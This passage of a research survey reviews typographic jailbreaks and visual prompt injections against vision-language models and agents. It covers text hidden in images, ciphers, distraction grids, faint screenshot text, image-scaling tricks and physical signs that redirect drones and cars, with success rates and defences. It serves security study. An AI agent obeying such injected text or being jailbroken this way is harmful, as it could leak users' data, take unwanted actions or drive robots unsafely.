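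The researchers also tested nine visual transformations at 20 pixels: two rotations, two strengths of blur, random noise, lower contrast, inverted colours, a grey background, and a combination of blur, noise and low contrast. They count ten because they include the undistorted image.

They ran Qwen3-VL-4B on their own hardware and reached GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral-Large-3 through Microsoft's Azure service with the guardrails turned off, so the results describe the models without their usual filters. GPT-4o judged all the responses. A response counted as a success if it contained any information that could help someone with harmful intent, even if it also included warnings. The May study used a much stricter definition of success.

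| Form of the prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |
| Image, 6 pixels | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| Image, 8 pixels | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| Image, 10 pixels | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| Image, 20 pixels | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| Image, 28 pixels | 5.7% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 46.0% |
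| 20 pixels, rotated by 90° | 4.8% | 9.2% | 39.9% | 18.2% |
| 20 pixels, heavy blur | 2.7% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 25.2% |

Attack success rose steeply as the letters grew from 6 to 10 pixels, then levelled off. Balakrishnan and colleagues place the threshold at about 8 to 10 pixels, where the models begin to read the text reliably.

The researchers ran the undistorted 20-pixel images twice, which gives an idea of how much the rates vary by chance. The rates were 48.2% and 43.4% for Qwen3-VL-4B, and 7.7% and 6.0% for GPT-4o. The paper suggests that a grey background slightly helped the attack on GPT-4o, where the rate was 8.1%, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

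Noise, low contrast and inverted colours had little effect on success rates. In an earlier test, Gong and colleagues similarly found that adding heavy noise to FigStep's large letters lowered success by at most six percentage points. Rotation had a much larger effect, cutting Mistral's rate by about half. In the Cisco paper's figures, Claude's rate also fell by about half, from 18% to between 8% and 9%, though the paper describes Claude as relatively stable under rotation. Only GPT-4o's rate, which was already low, changed little.

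Typed prompts succeeded 36% of the time on GPT-4o and 47% on Claude, compared with 8% and 22% for images at the best font size for each model. The gap was smaller on Mistral and Qwen. These results appear to contradict FigStep's, but the prompts were different. Most SALAD-Bench prompts already contain a jailbreak that a person or program wrote for typed text. One type, GCG, adds a string of characters that an automated search has found to weaken refusals. On GPT-4o, GCG prompts succeeded 76% of the time when typed and 5% as images, and they account for about half of all typed successes. Images probably do worse here because the string depends on the exact tokens it produces, and an image produces no text tokens.

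That is only part of the explanation, because the human-style jailbreaks that made up 58% of the set also succeeded more often as typed text than as images, by 10% to 2% on GPT-4o and 43% to 21% on Claude. Images might work better than typed text against a deployed service whose filters catch typed jailbreaks but cannot read images.

### Embedding distance as a predictor

Balakrishnan and colleagues then asked whether an outside model could predict which images would work. They used two embedding models that, like CLIP, place texts and images in one space, and measured how far each image lay from the prompt it displayed:

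d(p, I) = ‖ ImageEnc(I) / ‖ImageEnc(I)‖ − TextEnc(p) / ‖TextEnc(p)‖ ‖₂

Here p is the prompt and I is the image. ImageEnc and TextEnc turn them into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Dividing each vector by its length leaves only its direction, and the outer bars with the subscript 2 denote the straight-line distance between the results. If θ is the angle between the vectors, the formula reduces to d = √(2 − 2 cos θ). The distance is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and about 1.41 when they are at right angles.

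The average distance fell from 1.265 at 6 pixels to 1.090 at 28 with the embedding model JinaCLIP, and from 0.976 at 6 pixels to 0.739 at 26 with Qwen3-VL-Embedding. Across the twelve font sizes, ASR tended to be higher on all four models when the distance was shorter. The correlations ranged from −0.71 to −0.80 for JinaCLIP and from −0.81 to −0.93 for Qwen3-VL-Embedding, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

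Across the distortions, the correlations ranged from −0.72 to −0.89 for JinaCLIP and from −0.63 to −0.99 for Qwen3-VL-Embedding. The weakest, −0.63 for GPT-4o, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052).

These correlations are strong, but each font-size correlation uses only twelve points, one average per size. Much of the pattern comes from the smallest letters. Between 10 and 28 pixels, JinaCLIP's distance kept falling while success stayed roughly level. The distance is therefore a good indicator of whether text is too small or blurred to read, but it is less useful for comparing images that a model can read easily.

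The distance between an image and its text also fails to predict which kinds of prompt succeed. Prompts from GPTFuzz, a program that generates jailbreaks, had the shortest average distance in JinaCLIP, 1.07, yet never succeeded as images on GPT-4o. Prompts from another program, TAP, had an average distance of 1.12 and succeeded 38% of the time. A defender who blocked images by distance alone would block some attempts that would fail anyway and let through others that are more likely to succeed. A harmless sign in clear letters would also score as close to its text, because the distance measures how well an image matches its words, not what they request.

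### Reading the text and agreeing to the request

A typographic jailbreak has to meet two conditions. The model must be able to read the request, and it must not refuse. The ASR is the product of the two:

ASR = P(read) × P(comply | read)

The second factor is the probability that the model complies once it has read the text. In the font-size test, the first factor explains the steep rise up to 10 pixels, but it probably explains little of the difference between models at 20 pixels, because larger letters no longer helped any of them at that size. Mistral's rate of 74% and GPT-4o's 8% at 20 pixels mainly reflect how often each model refuses.

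The same ASR can therefore have opposite causes. A model that refuses every request scores 0%, and so does one that cannot read the image. If the developer improves the second model's ability to read images without improving its refusals, its ASR will rise. In 2023, Gong and colleagues found signs that ASR depends on how well a model reads the image. Two changes to the appearance of FigStep's image reduced its success rate on MiniGPT-4 from 72% to 46% and 22%, but the rate stayed at 64% or above on LLaVA, which handled the altered images better.

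In *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026) tried to separate the two conditions and find out whether embedding distance has a causal effect. They took images with tiny, rotated or blurred text and made limited changes to the pixels that brought each image closer to its text in the embedding space. They compared the responses before and after these changes, using 50 prompts for each kind of degradation.

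With 6-pixel text, GPT-4o at first failed to read 35 of the 50 images and refused 10. After the changes made the text easier to read, it failed to read only 10 but refused 28, and one attack succeeded. With heavily blurred text, by contrast, Claude's empty responses fell from 39 to 14, and successful attacks rose from none to 28%.

The changes could also reduce refusals. With text rotated by 90°, Claude refused 27 of the original images and 19 of the altered ones, while its empty responses fell from 13 to 8. The attack succeeded 22% of the time with the altered images. Balakrishnan and Mendapara conclude that the changes both restored readability and weakened refusals, and that the relative size of each effect depended on the model and the type of degradation.

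The evidence for a causal effect on refusals is weaker than the evidence on readability. The researchers selected prompts that had failed as degraded images on both GPT-4o and Claude, so the starting success rate was zero. Because models' outputs vary, some of those prompts might have succeeded on a second attempt without any changes. The comparison also lacks a control group of images with random changes of the same size, which would show whether the effect came from moving closer to the text.

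On Mistral, the changes sometimes made the attack less successful. For images with blur, noise and low contrast combined, the success rate fell from 86% to 74%, and refusals rose from one to seven. A shorter embedding distance therefore does not always help the attacker, possibly because clearer text also makes it easier for a model to recognise a request it should refuse.

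## Jailbreaks that disguise the request inside an image

FigStep had a 0% success rate against GPT-4o in the October 2026 study because the model refused outright. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing its harmful content was, and none of GPT-4o's answers scored above 0.011. Newer attacks make the model reconstruct the request from altered text, scattered parts, symbols or the context of a picture, instead of showing it the whole request in readable form.

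### Altered text and a cover story

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Jailbreak Large Vision-Language Models Through Multi-Modal Linkage* that FigStep fails on newer models because it leaves the harmful words in plain view and uses a neutral typed message. Even models that don't refuse often give warnings instead of an answer. Their attack, MML, changes both the image and the typed message. It mirrors or rotates the text in the image, encodes it in Base64, or swaps its words for harmless ones, so that "Steps to fold a paper boat" might become "Steps to fold a lemon pancake". The typed message explains how to undo the change and sets the task in a fictional story.

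On FigStep's 500 questions, MML succeeded 96% to 98% of the time on GPT-4o, compared with 33% for FigStep. MML succeeded least often on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with success rates from 22% for Base64 to 69% for mirrored text.

The story explains much of the effect on GPT-4o. Disguising the text without the story raised the success rate from 34% to 75%. Adding the story while leaving the text readable raised it to 90%, and combining the two raised it to 96%. The disguise therefore added 41 percentage points without the story but only about six with it. Wang and colleagues suggest that models lose their safety behaviour when they follow complicated, multi-step instructions, which could also happen with typed instructions.

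### Requests split across many tiles

*Distraction is All You Need for Multimodal Large Language Model Jailbreaking* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) presents CS-DJ, an attack that splits the request into three less obvious sub-questions. It draws each sub-question as a tile of text and arranges the tiles in a grid with nine photographs, which a program picks to differ as much as possible from the request and from each other. In the typed message, the attacker asks the model to address all the sub-questions together and suggests that the photographs may be useful.

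Yang and colleagues explain the attack by a "Distraction Hypothesis", which holds that a complex image gives the model more to process and so weakens its defences. To measure distraction, they use CLIP to turn the request and the photographs into vectors v and add up the distances between them:

D = Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖₂

D grows with the number of photographs and with the differences between them. On 750 harmful requests, CS-DJ succeeded 52% of the time on average across four closed models. Separate tests on GPT-4o varied the image:

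| Image shown to GPT-4o | Success rate | D |
|---|---|---|
| The whole request as text | 3.2% | – |
| Three sub-questions | 18.8% | 0 |
| Sub-questions and nine tiles of random noise | 20.0% | not reported |
| Sub-questions and one photograph repeated nine times | 24.7% | 399 |
| Sub-questions and nine photographs chosen for similarity | 32.5% | 1,379 |
| Sub-questions and nine contrasting photographs | 43.7% | 1,879 |

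The pattern fits the hypothesis, but splitting the request had a large effect even without photographs. Six sub-questions alone reached 30%. Yang and colleagues also concede that D tracks success only when they vary one image feature at a time.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the attack works without photographs. In *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking*, they replaced the photographs with nine unrelated questions about science and culture, also drawn as text. Their attack, Text-DJ, succeeded 44% to 64% of the time on six models, compared with 34% to 56% for CS-DJ. Placing OpenAI's moderation service in front of three Qwen models did not lower its success rate.

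In further tests on the Qwen models, Text-DJ failed when the request was not split into sub-questions or when the unrelated questions were left out. It also did worse when the questions were typed instead of shown in an image. Chen, Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that images bypass safety training for text. However, the typed version listed the sub-questions after all the unrelated ones, while the image grid mixed the two. Position affected success in another of their tests, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the image.

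### An invented conversation

VisCo, the attack in *Visual Contextual Attack* (2025), fabricates an earlier conversation about an image and then makes its request as if continuing it. The model has no separate record to check this conversation against. VisCo has four strategies for building the conversation. A second stage rewords the final request to hide its harmful terms while keeping its meaning.

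VisCo is based on the idea that a realistic, complete scenario makes a model more likely to accept a harmful request. CS-DJ uses photographs that are as irrelevant as possible, which suggests nearly the opposite about the picture. Both attacks also change the wording, so neither success rate shows which kind of picture helps.

### Four attacks with matched text versions

Azulay and colleagues compared images with text more directly. They built four visual attacks and gave each a typed counterpart.

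The visual cipher replaces every word of the request with a symbol. One image contains a legend that matches symbols to words, including some that the request does not use, and a second image shows the request as a row of symbols. In the typed version, made-up words replace the symbols.

The other three attacks replace the revealing words in the typed request with placeholders, and the model has to work out what they stand for. In an object swap, a picture might show a cook beating eggs with a banana, so that the model infers "whisk". A word swap changes a word on something recognisable, such as a book cover or film poster, and leaves the rest of the design intact. Both swaps have the same text counterpart, a set of sentences in which a harmless word replaces the original. The fourth attack uses picture riddles based on analogies, such as a bird, a nest and a bee to suggest "hive". Its text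 counterpart puts similar riddles in words.

The researchers tested 159 harmful requests from the public HarmBench collection on six models. Two of the three judge models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, were also among the six tested. All three judges agreed in 84% of 3,975 evaluations, and only 24 of their disagreements were between a rating of refusal and a rating of full compliance.

Each cell below gives the success rate for the image version, then the text version. The researchers made five attempts per request with ciphers and swaps. For riddles, they tried every combination of candidate riddles and counted a success if any combination worked.

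| Model | Cipher | Object swap | Word swap | Riddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.9% / 10.7% | 4.1% / 8.1% | 12.9% / 8.1% | 13.8% / 39.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.5% / 89.3% | 52.0% / 58.8% | 32.8% / 58.8% | 52.2% / 67.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.5% / 15.1% | 45.6% / 19.0% | 48.6% / 19.0% | 6.3% / not reported |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.2% / 5.7% | 11.5% / 16.9% | 14.4% / 16.9% | 13.2% / 24.5% |
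| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.2% / 86.8% | 35.6% / 29.5% | 51.5% / 29.5% | 29.6% / 51.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 87.4% / 84.9% | 41.1% / 39.0% | 58.1% / 39.0% | 38.4% / 62.3% |

Azulay and colleagues conclude that there is a "cross-modality alignment gap", meaning that safety training on text does not automatically carry over to harmful requests in images. Their best example is the cipher on Claude Haiku 4.5. The gap was smaller with a single attempt per request, with success rates of 15% for images and 4% for text. The gap also varied by subject. On cybercrime requests, the visual cipher succeeded 73% of the time and the typed one 6%, but on misinformation both succeeded 33% of the time.

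Images did better in 11 of the table's 23 comparisons and text in 12, although some differences amount to only one request. Typed riddles did better on every model with results for both. The word-swap figures for images may be slightly too high because, according to an appendix, partial answers counted as successes, while the main text defines success as full compliance.

Azulay and colleagues attribute the weak results of picture riddles to misunderstanding, and their data partly support this. Haiku misunderstood 68% of picture riddles and 37% of typed ones. But among the riddles it did not misunderstand, it complied fully with only 17% of the picture versions, compared with 35% of the typed ones. Haiku also misunderstood more visual ciphers (37%) than typed ones (under 1%), yet it complied with 21% of the remaining visual ciphers and only 4% of the remaining typed ones. These calculations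 assume that the model understood every request it refused, which may not always be true, but they suggest that differences in understanding don't fully explain either result.

### The controlled study of October 2026

Chen, Dawoud and colleagues tested MML, CS-DJ and VisCo on the same 313 requests and five models as FigStep. They also sent the requests undisguised, either alone or with a harmless, unrelated picture.

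| Input | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma-3-4B | GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed request | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 6.7% | 8.6% |
| Typed request, harmless picture | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.8% | 10.9% |
| MML, mirrored | 81% | 2% | 90% | 96% | 78% |
| MML, Base64 | 83% | 0% | 41% | 95% | 39% |
| CS-DJ | 28% | 32% | 29% | 60% | 84% |
| VisCo | 26% | 3% | 24% | 57% | 67% |

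No attack was the most effective on every model. MML did best on GPT-4o but almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where CS-DJ succeeded about a third of the time. MML's low success rate on Claude may be partly due to Anthropic's service intercepting requests. When the researchers filled CS-DJ's picture tiles with random noise, the service returned an error or an empty reply for all 313 requests. They did not check whether it also intercepted MML.

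On GPT-4o, the bare request succeeded 1.3% of the time, compared with 0% with a harmless picture attached and 28.4% with a CS-DJ composite. Attaching a harmless picture therefore did not weaken refusals. The composite also split the request and came with different typed instructions, so the increase reflects the whole attack rather than the picture alone.

The researchers compared pairs of images with the same harmful instruction to separate the effects of different image features. They recorded each image's number of tiles, variety of pixel values, compressed file size, picture source, and CLIP similarity to the request. They attributed a change in jailbreak success to one feature only if no other measured feature differed between the two images.

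One finding met this rule. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the researchers started with composites whose nine picture tiles showed scenes generated to match the request. They then exchanged the scenes between requests so that none kept its own. Each request had three attempts in each condition. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the shares of successful attempts for request i with matching and exchanged scenes, the average difference over n requests is

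Δ = (1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)

The success rate was 11.9 percentage points higher when the scene matched the request than when it did not. To test whether chance could explain the difference, the researchers pooled the six results for each request and randomly reassigned them to the two conditions 10,000 times. No reassignment produced a difference as large. The difference was still 8.9 points when they exchanged scenes only between requests about the same type of harm.

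This is good evidence that the relation between picture and request affects this model's responses, but the reason is unclear. A matching scene may make the model more likely to comply, or a mismatched harmful scene may make it more likely to refuse. An automated search found refusal phrases in 64% of the answers with exchanged scenes and 50% of those with matching scenes, which fits both explanations. Testing harmless generated scenes would help distinguish them, but the researchers did not do this. They found no significant effect on the other four models. They also set their rule for assigning causes after collecting the data.

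The study also shows how easily such comparisons can mislead. In one test, success on GPT-4o rose from 0.3% with one tile to 4.8% with four and 31% with twelve. The program added the sub-questions last, so only the twelve-tile image contained them, and the rise can't be attributed to the number of tiles alone. Layout details may matter too. On Gemma-3-4B, CS-DJ succeeded 60% of the time when white borders surrounded the photographs and 41% when the program resized them to fill their squares, a larger difference than matching scenes made on Qwen.

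### Distraction, context or weak visual training

The best test of distraction kept twelve tiles and the same three sub-questions, and varied how many different pictures filled the other nine. With one, three and nine pictures, the attack's success rates were 46%, 46% and 45% on Gemma and 19%, 21% and 22% on Qwen, with no significant difference on either model. These results count against variety as a general cause, though they do not refute Yang and colleagues' result on GPT-4o, which was not tested. Gemma's response to random noise also counts against variety, because the success rate was 73% with noise and 41% with ordinary photographs. On GPT-4o, Yang and colleagues had found that noise hardly helped.

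When Chen, Dawoud and colleagues placed a FigStep image beside three unrelated photographs, the attack's success rate rose from 29% to 64% on Gemma and from 73% to 89% on GLM. But blank panels alone raised Gemma's rate to 46%, and GPT-4o's rate stayed at zero throughout.

CS-DJ's distraction attack did not depend on drawing the model's attention away from the harmful text in any way that explains when it worked. The three sub-question tiles, which contain that text, would receive 25% of the attention to the image if every tile received the same amount. On Qwen they received 39% to 47%, and this share barely changed between matching and exchanged scenes, even though the success rate changed. On Gemma they received about 25% in every condition.

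The evidence that context helps comes mainly from the matching scenes. VisCo's results are consistent with this, but VisCo changes too many things at once to serve as a separate test. A typed story was the context that helped MML most on GPT-4o.

Weak visual safety training is a plausible explanation for Haiku's cipher results, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro's object and word swaps, which succeeded more than twice as often in images as in text. It cannot explain why typed ciphers succeeded 85% to 89% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash and both Qwen models. Those models' safety training failed to cover requests that they had to decode, whether the code was visual or typed. ArtPrompt exploited the same weakness with words drawn from typed characters.

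Azulay and colleagues also looked for the weakness inside Qwen3-VL-32B, using a "refusal direction". They took the average internal activation h for harmful prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones:

r = mean(h | harmful) − mean(h | harmless)

The more closely the activation for a new prompt aligns with r, the stronger the model's refusal signal. In the later layers, the signal was strongest for harmful text, weaker for harmful images, and much weaker when a harmless object replaced the harmful one in the image. The difference between harmful text and harmful images supports the idea of a gap between the two modalities. But the signal was also low when the same swap was made in text, so disguising a request can suppress the signal without any image.

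In the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, Azulay and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts activations at intermediate layers into word probabilities. After an object swap, words for the original dangerous object could remain likely in the later layers, even though the picture showed something like a banana. The two results suggest that a model can recover the hidden meaning without triggering a refusal. Azulay and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. It comes from two different models, the word probabilities are averages over only 20 pairs of images, and they did not strengthen the refusal signal to see whether refusals returned.

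Azulay and colleagues also warn that disguises may become more effective as models get better at interpreting them, because many attacks failed when the model misunderstood the request. Stronger models are not always more vulnerable, however. The visual cipher succeeded 98% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash but only 15% on the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, while word swaps succeeded more often on Pro. Even when an attack gets past a model's refusals, the model usually answers in plain words, and in their tests a small classifier that read only the replies caught most of the harmful answers to the visual cipher.

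## Injected text in screenshots, resized images and physical scenes

In a typographic jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and a classifier can check the model's answer for harmful content. In a typographic injection, a third party puts readable text where someone else's agent will see it, such as on a web page or a street sign. The injected instruction may only be to click a button or turn left, in which case the agent's output contains nothing that a harm classifier would catch.

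### From the page to the click

Suppose Maria asks an agent to find the cheapest television in an online shop. The browser draws the page, and the agent's software takes a screenshot and may shrink it to a size that the model accepts. The vision encoder processes the image, and the model writes an action, such as a click at a certain position. The software performs the click and takes the next screenshot. *SnapGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting injections in screenshots, describes an agent that chooses each action from three inputs:

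aₜ = π(p, hₜ, xₜ)

Here π is the model, p contains the system prompt and the user's request, hₜ is the history of earlier screenshots and actions, and xₜ is the current screenshot. The attacker controls only part of xₜ. But each screenshot becomes part of the history, so injected text can stay in the context after the agent has left the page.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes computer-use agents, which see only the screenshot and reply with screen coordinates, from browser-use agents, which also get a numbered list of the page's buttons and fields with their labels. Neither the screenshot nor the list includes the address a button leads to, whereas a person at a desktop browser can usually read a link's address by hovering over it before clicking.

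### Text too faint for a person to notice

Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes an attack on this feature. Brave, which makes a rival browser, published it in October 2025. The attacker writes instructions in faint light blue on a yellow background, which the user can barely see. Comet extracted the words and passed them to its model without separating them from the user's question, and the model then used its browser tools as the attacker wanted.

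Comet's code is not public, so Chaikin and Sahib could not tell whether a separate text-recognition program read the words. If one did, an ordinary text filter could have checked its output.

Fellou, another AI browser, showed some resistance to hidden instructions but followed visible ones. It sent a page's content to its model as soon as the user asked it to open the site, even without a request for a summary. Visible text therefore gave the user little protection, because the model received it before the user could object.

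Both browsers act with the user's logins, so an injected instruction could reach a bank or email account. Brave notified Fellou on 20 August and Perplexity on 1 October, then published the details on 21 October.

### Text that appears when software shrinks the image

Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes pictures that look harmless at full size but show an instruction when an application shrinks them. The user sees the original, and the model receives the smaller copy.

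Shrinking an image replaces several pixels with one. Take a row of twelve pixels, where 0 is black and 255 is white, and reduce each group of four to a single pixel:

240 240 0 240 | 240 240 240 240 | 240 240 0 240

The simplest method, nearest-neighbour interpolation, keeps one pixel from each group and discards the others. If it keeps the third pixel of each group, the new row is 0, 240, 0, or two black pixels with a light one between them. At full size, a person sees a light row with two dark specks. Averaging each group would instead produce 180, 240, 180, which is light grey throughout. An attacker who knows which pixels the program keeps can decide what the small image shows and use the other pixels for a different picture. The underlying effect, called aliasing, occurs when samples are too far apart to capture the detail between them.

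Bicubic interpolation, a smoother method, computes each new pixel from a block of 16 old ones and gives them different weights. In one common version, if the new pixel lies midway along a row of four, the weights in that row are −0.0625, 0.5625, 0.5625 and −0.0625. Brightening the middle two pixels by 40 raises the result by 45, while brightening the outer two by 40 lowers it by 5. An attacker can therefore change the small image a lot by adjusting the pixels with the most weight. Trail of Bits hid such adjustments in the dark areas of a picture, and when the picture was shrunk, the background there turned red while the letters stayed black.

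Software libraries implement these methods differently, so the attacker has to find out which implementation a service uses. Trail of Bits did this by submitting test patterns, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, and studying how each service distorted them.

In the main demonstration, a user gave a picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, which showed no preview. Text hidden in the picture made the assistant email data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker through Zapier, a service that connects applications. The theft also depended on the Zapier connection's default configuration, which approved every tool call automatically.

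The method worked on Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI agent not made by Google. It also worked on Google's Vertex AI Studio, which displayed the full-size picture while the model received the small one.

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them, or showing the user exactly what the model receives. A preview helps someone who uploads a single picture, but users are unlikely to inspect every screenshot an agent takes.

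Shrinking an image can also defeat an injection if the letters become smaller than 8 to 10 pixels, which Balakrishnan and colleagues give as the threshold for reliable reading.

### Two visible texts, of which models read one

Image size can also determine which of two visible texts a model reads. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) used a font that draws two letters in every position, one as a thin, sharp outline and the other as soft shading. They made 300 images with it and showed them to ten people and six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.

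| Text read without error | People | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Outline, 512 × 512 pixels | 99.7% | 80.3% to 99.7% |
| Shading, 512 × 512 pixels | 96.3% | 0% to 1.0% |
| Outline, 64 × 64 pixels | 0% | 0% |
| Shading, 64 × 64 pixels | 98.7% | 93.7% to 100% |

People read both texts in 96% of the larger images. The models almost never read the shading, even when the prompt said there were two texts and told them to ignore the outlines. They often gave a second text, but it was usually unrelated to the real one. In the smaller images the outlines disappeared, and the models read the shading about as well as people did. The models can evidently recognise shaded letters, so the sharp outlines probably keep them from reading the shading when both are visible.

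İncidelen and colleagues tested transcription, not attacks, and used only one font style and two sizes. Their result still suggests a problem for filters that check an image at full size when the agent receives a smaller copy, because the two may read different words in the same picture.

### How often agents follow injected text

Brave and Trail of Bits attacked products already in use but did not measure how often their attacks succeed. The available success rates come from laboratory tests on copied pages and prepared screenshots.

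In *MIRAGE*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate phone apps. They took 96 screenshots from ten apps, including Amazon, WhatsApp and TikTok, and replaced text in places where any user can write, such as reviews and comments. An image-editing model drew the new text in each app's style. For example, a planted review might lead an agent looking for comments on battery life to add the product to the cart. An attack counted as successful if the agent's next action was the one the attacker wanted.

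Across 1,111 altered screenshots, the attack success rate ranged from 23.0% for Qwen3-VL-32B to 30.2% for GPT-4o-mini. The app affected the success rate more than the model did, with averages of 43% on Amazon and 20% on TikTok, and the attacker's goal had the largest effect. How realistic a screenshot looked had almost no correlation with whether the attack worked (−0.03), so filtering out clumsy-looking text would not reliably stop the successful attacks.

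The rates may include some ordinary mistakes. Guo and colleagues chose user goals for which at least one piece of user-written content was a plausible wrong target, so an agent could pick that target without being influenced by the injected words.

AdaptiveVPI, a November 2026 benchmark by Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, reports much higher rates. Its attacks are pop-ups on copies of ten websites. Each pop-up prompts the visitor to confirm they are human, sign in again or allow notifications, without mentioning a harmful goal. Clicking its button starts a download or opens a fake sign-in or permission page. The six pop-ups, three click outcomes and ten sites combine to make 180 pages for each of the two kinds of agent.

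The attacker in this benchmark knows how the agent's defence works but not its weights. A language model rewrites the pop-up and changes its appearance for up to ten rounds, using the defence's responses as feedback. The researchers recorded whether the agent reached the attacker's page, whether it interacted with it, and whether it completed the harmful action. Under this adaptive attack, computer-use agents completed the action in 91.87% of cases on average across ten defence set-ups, and browser-use agents did so in 91.99% across eleven.

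Several features of the test favour the attacker. The website behind each pop-up was only a picture, and the pop-up had a single button, so the agent had little else to click. The test counted any text typed into the fake sign-in page as a success, even if it was not a password. Legitimate websites also show such notices, and an agent that never clicked on them would fail at many ordinary tasks. The benchmark is therefore strong evidence that these agents cannot recognise a deceptive notice by its appearance, but the 92% is not an estimate of the risk on a working website. It also cannot be compared directly with the 23% to 30% for phone agents, because those agents faced fixed screenshots that nobody had adapted to a defence.

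An attack can change what a model writes without making anything happen on the computer. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed 600 attacks from the screenshot through the model's output to the executed command. The attacks used small, computer-optimised image patches rather than readable text, so they were not typographic injections. Success was 84.5% on the first of three measures, 47.0% on the second and 20.3% for the complete chain. Testing only the first measure would therefore have overstated full-chain success about fourfold.

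### From false labels to signs that steer robots

An attacker can also place text in front of a camera. Cao, Xing and colleagues (2024) studied how to make such text fit its surroundings in *SceneTAP*. Given a photograph and a question about it, a language model picks a plausible wrong answer and a surface where writing would look natural. An image generator then draws the text there. In one example, it puts the word "veggies" on the wall above an ice cream freezer.

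Digitally adding false labels to images raised the share of wrong answers from 15.8% to 33.8% on GPT-4o and from 26.0% to 56.6% on three open models. The researchers also printed their texts and photographed them in real scenes, but they present only four examples and no success rate. The labels, like the "iPod" note on the apple shown to CLIP, contain no instructions for the model.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used signs to change the decisions of drones and cars. Their attacker knows the robot's task and system prompt and can query the same model in advance. Because the attacker cannot predict the robot's exact view, a program searches for wording and colours that work across several images of a place. When GPT-4o had to choose a landing site for a drone, these signs succeeded in 72.8% of the images used in the search and 71.4% of new ones. Signs optimised for a single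 image had a success rate of 84.4% on that image but only 48.4% on new ones.

Wording mattered more than appearance. In the landing task, optimised colours with poorly chosen words succeeded 6.3% of the time, well-chosen words in plain colours 25.5%, and the full method 72.8%.

Burbano and colleagues then tested printed signs on a small robotic car with another vehicle in its way. GPT-4o wrongly chose to drive on in 4% of the photographs without a sign, 88% with a sign on the other vehicle, and 93% with a sign beside the route. The corresponding rates for InternVL2.5, an open model, were 17%, 54% and 42%. In one case, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned the danger of a collision but then cited the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. In a flight simulator, a drone always landed on a clear roof when there was no sign, but it landed on a cluttered roof in 92% of runs when a sign there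 said it was safe.

### Distance, angle and light

*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, January 2026) describes an attack that doesn't require knowing what the user will ask, because the sign addresses the model by name. In a small preliminary test, all four models ignored an instruction addressed to someone else and followed one that used the name they had been given. Two also followed an instruction with no name.

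For the full attack, a language model wrote 100 candidate sentences, and the researchers kept the one that another vision model read most reliably. They used CLIP to find the part of the scene likely to receive the most attention and placed the text there on an ordinary object, such as a paper bag. In simulated cities and buildings, the attack's success rates on ten models were mostly above 70%, but they were between 16% and 35% on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

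In a navigation task on a real wheeled vehicle, success ranged from 80% to 98% across six models. The researchers also varied the conditions and had ten volunteers rate how readable the text was from 1 to 5.

| Model | 1 m | 3 m | 5 m | Facing the sign | 45° to the side | 60° to the side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 82% | 36% | 93% | 69% | 12% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98% | 77% | 21% | 97% | 78% | 15% |
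| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 89% | 28% | 98% | 70% | 31% |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 85% | 31% | 99% | 71% | 9% |
| Gemini Flash | 92% | 76% | 17% | 95% | 82% | 18% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 81% | 50% | 5% | 67% | 53% | 3% |
| Readability for people | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The attack worked at viewing angles up to 45° but mostly failed at 60°, although Ling and colleagues describe it as highly robust to viewing angle. Distance protects a moving robot less than the table suggests, because the letters appear larger as the robot drives towards the sign, and each frame gives the attacker another attempt. Darkness reduced the attack's success rate against GPT-4o only from 98% to 95%, while blur from rough ground reduced it from 93% to 30%.

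Tilting the text affected models more than people. In one simulated city, a 45° tilt cut the attack's success rate on GPT-4o from 92% to 43%, although volunteers still gave the tilted text the top score for readability.

A reply counted as a success if it contained the word the attacker wanted, so a model that merely quoted the sign could have counted. The models date from 2024, and the researchers tested them in fairly controlled places. The effects of distance and angle depend largely on how readable the sign is, so they probably apply more widely than the success rates.

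### Signs that slow a robot down

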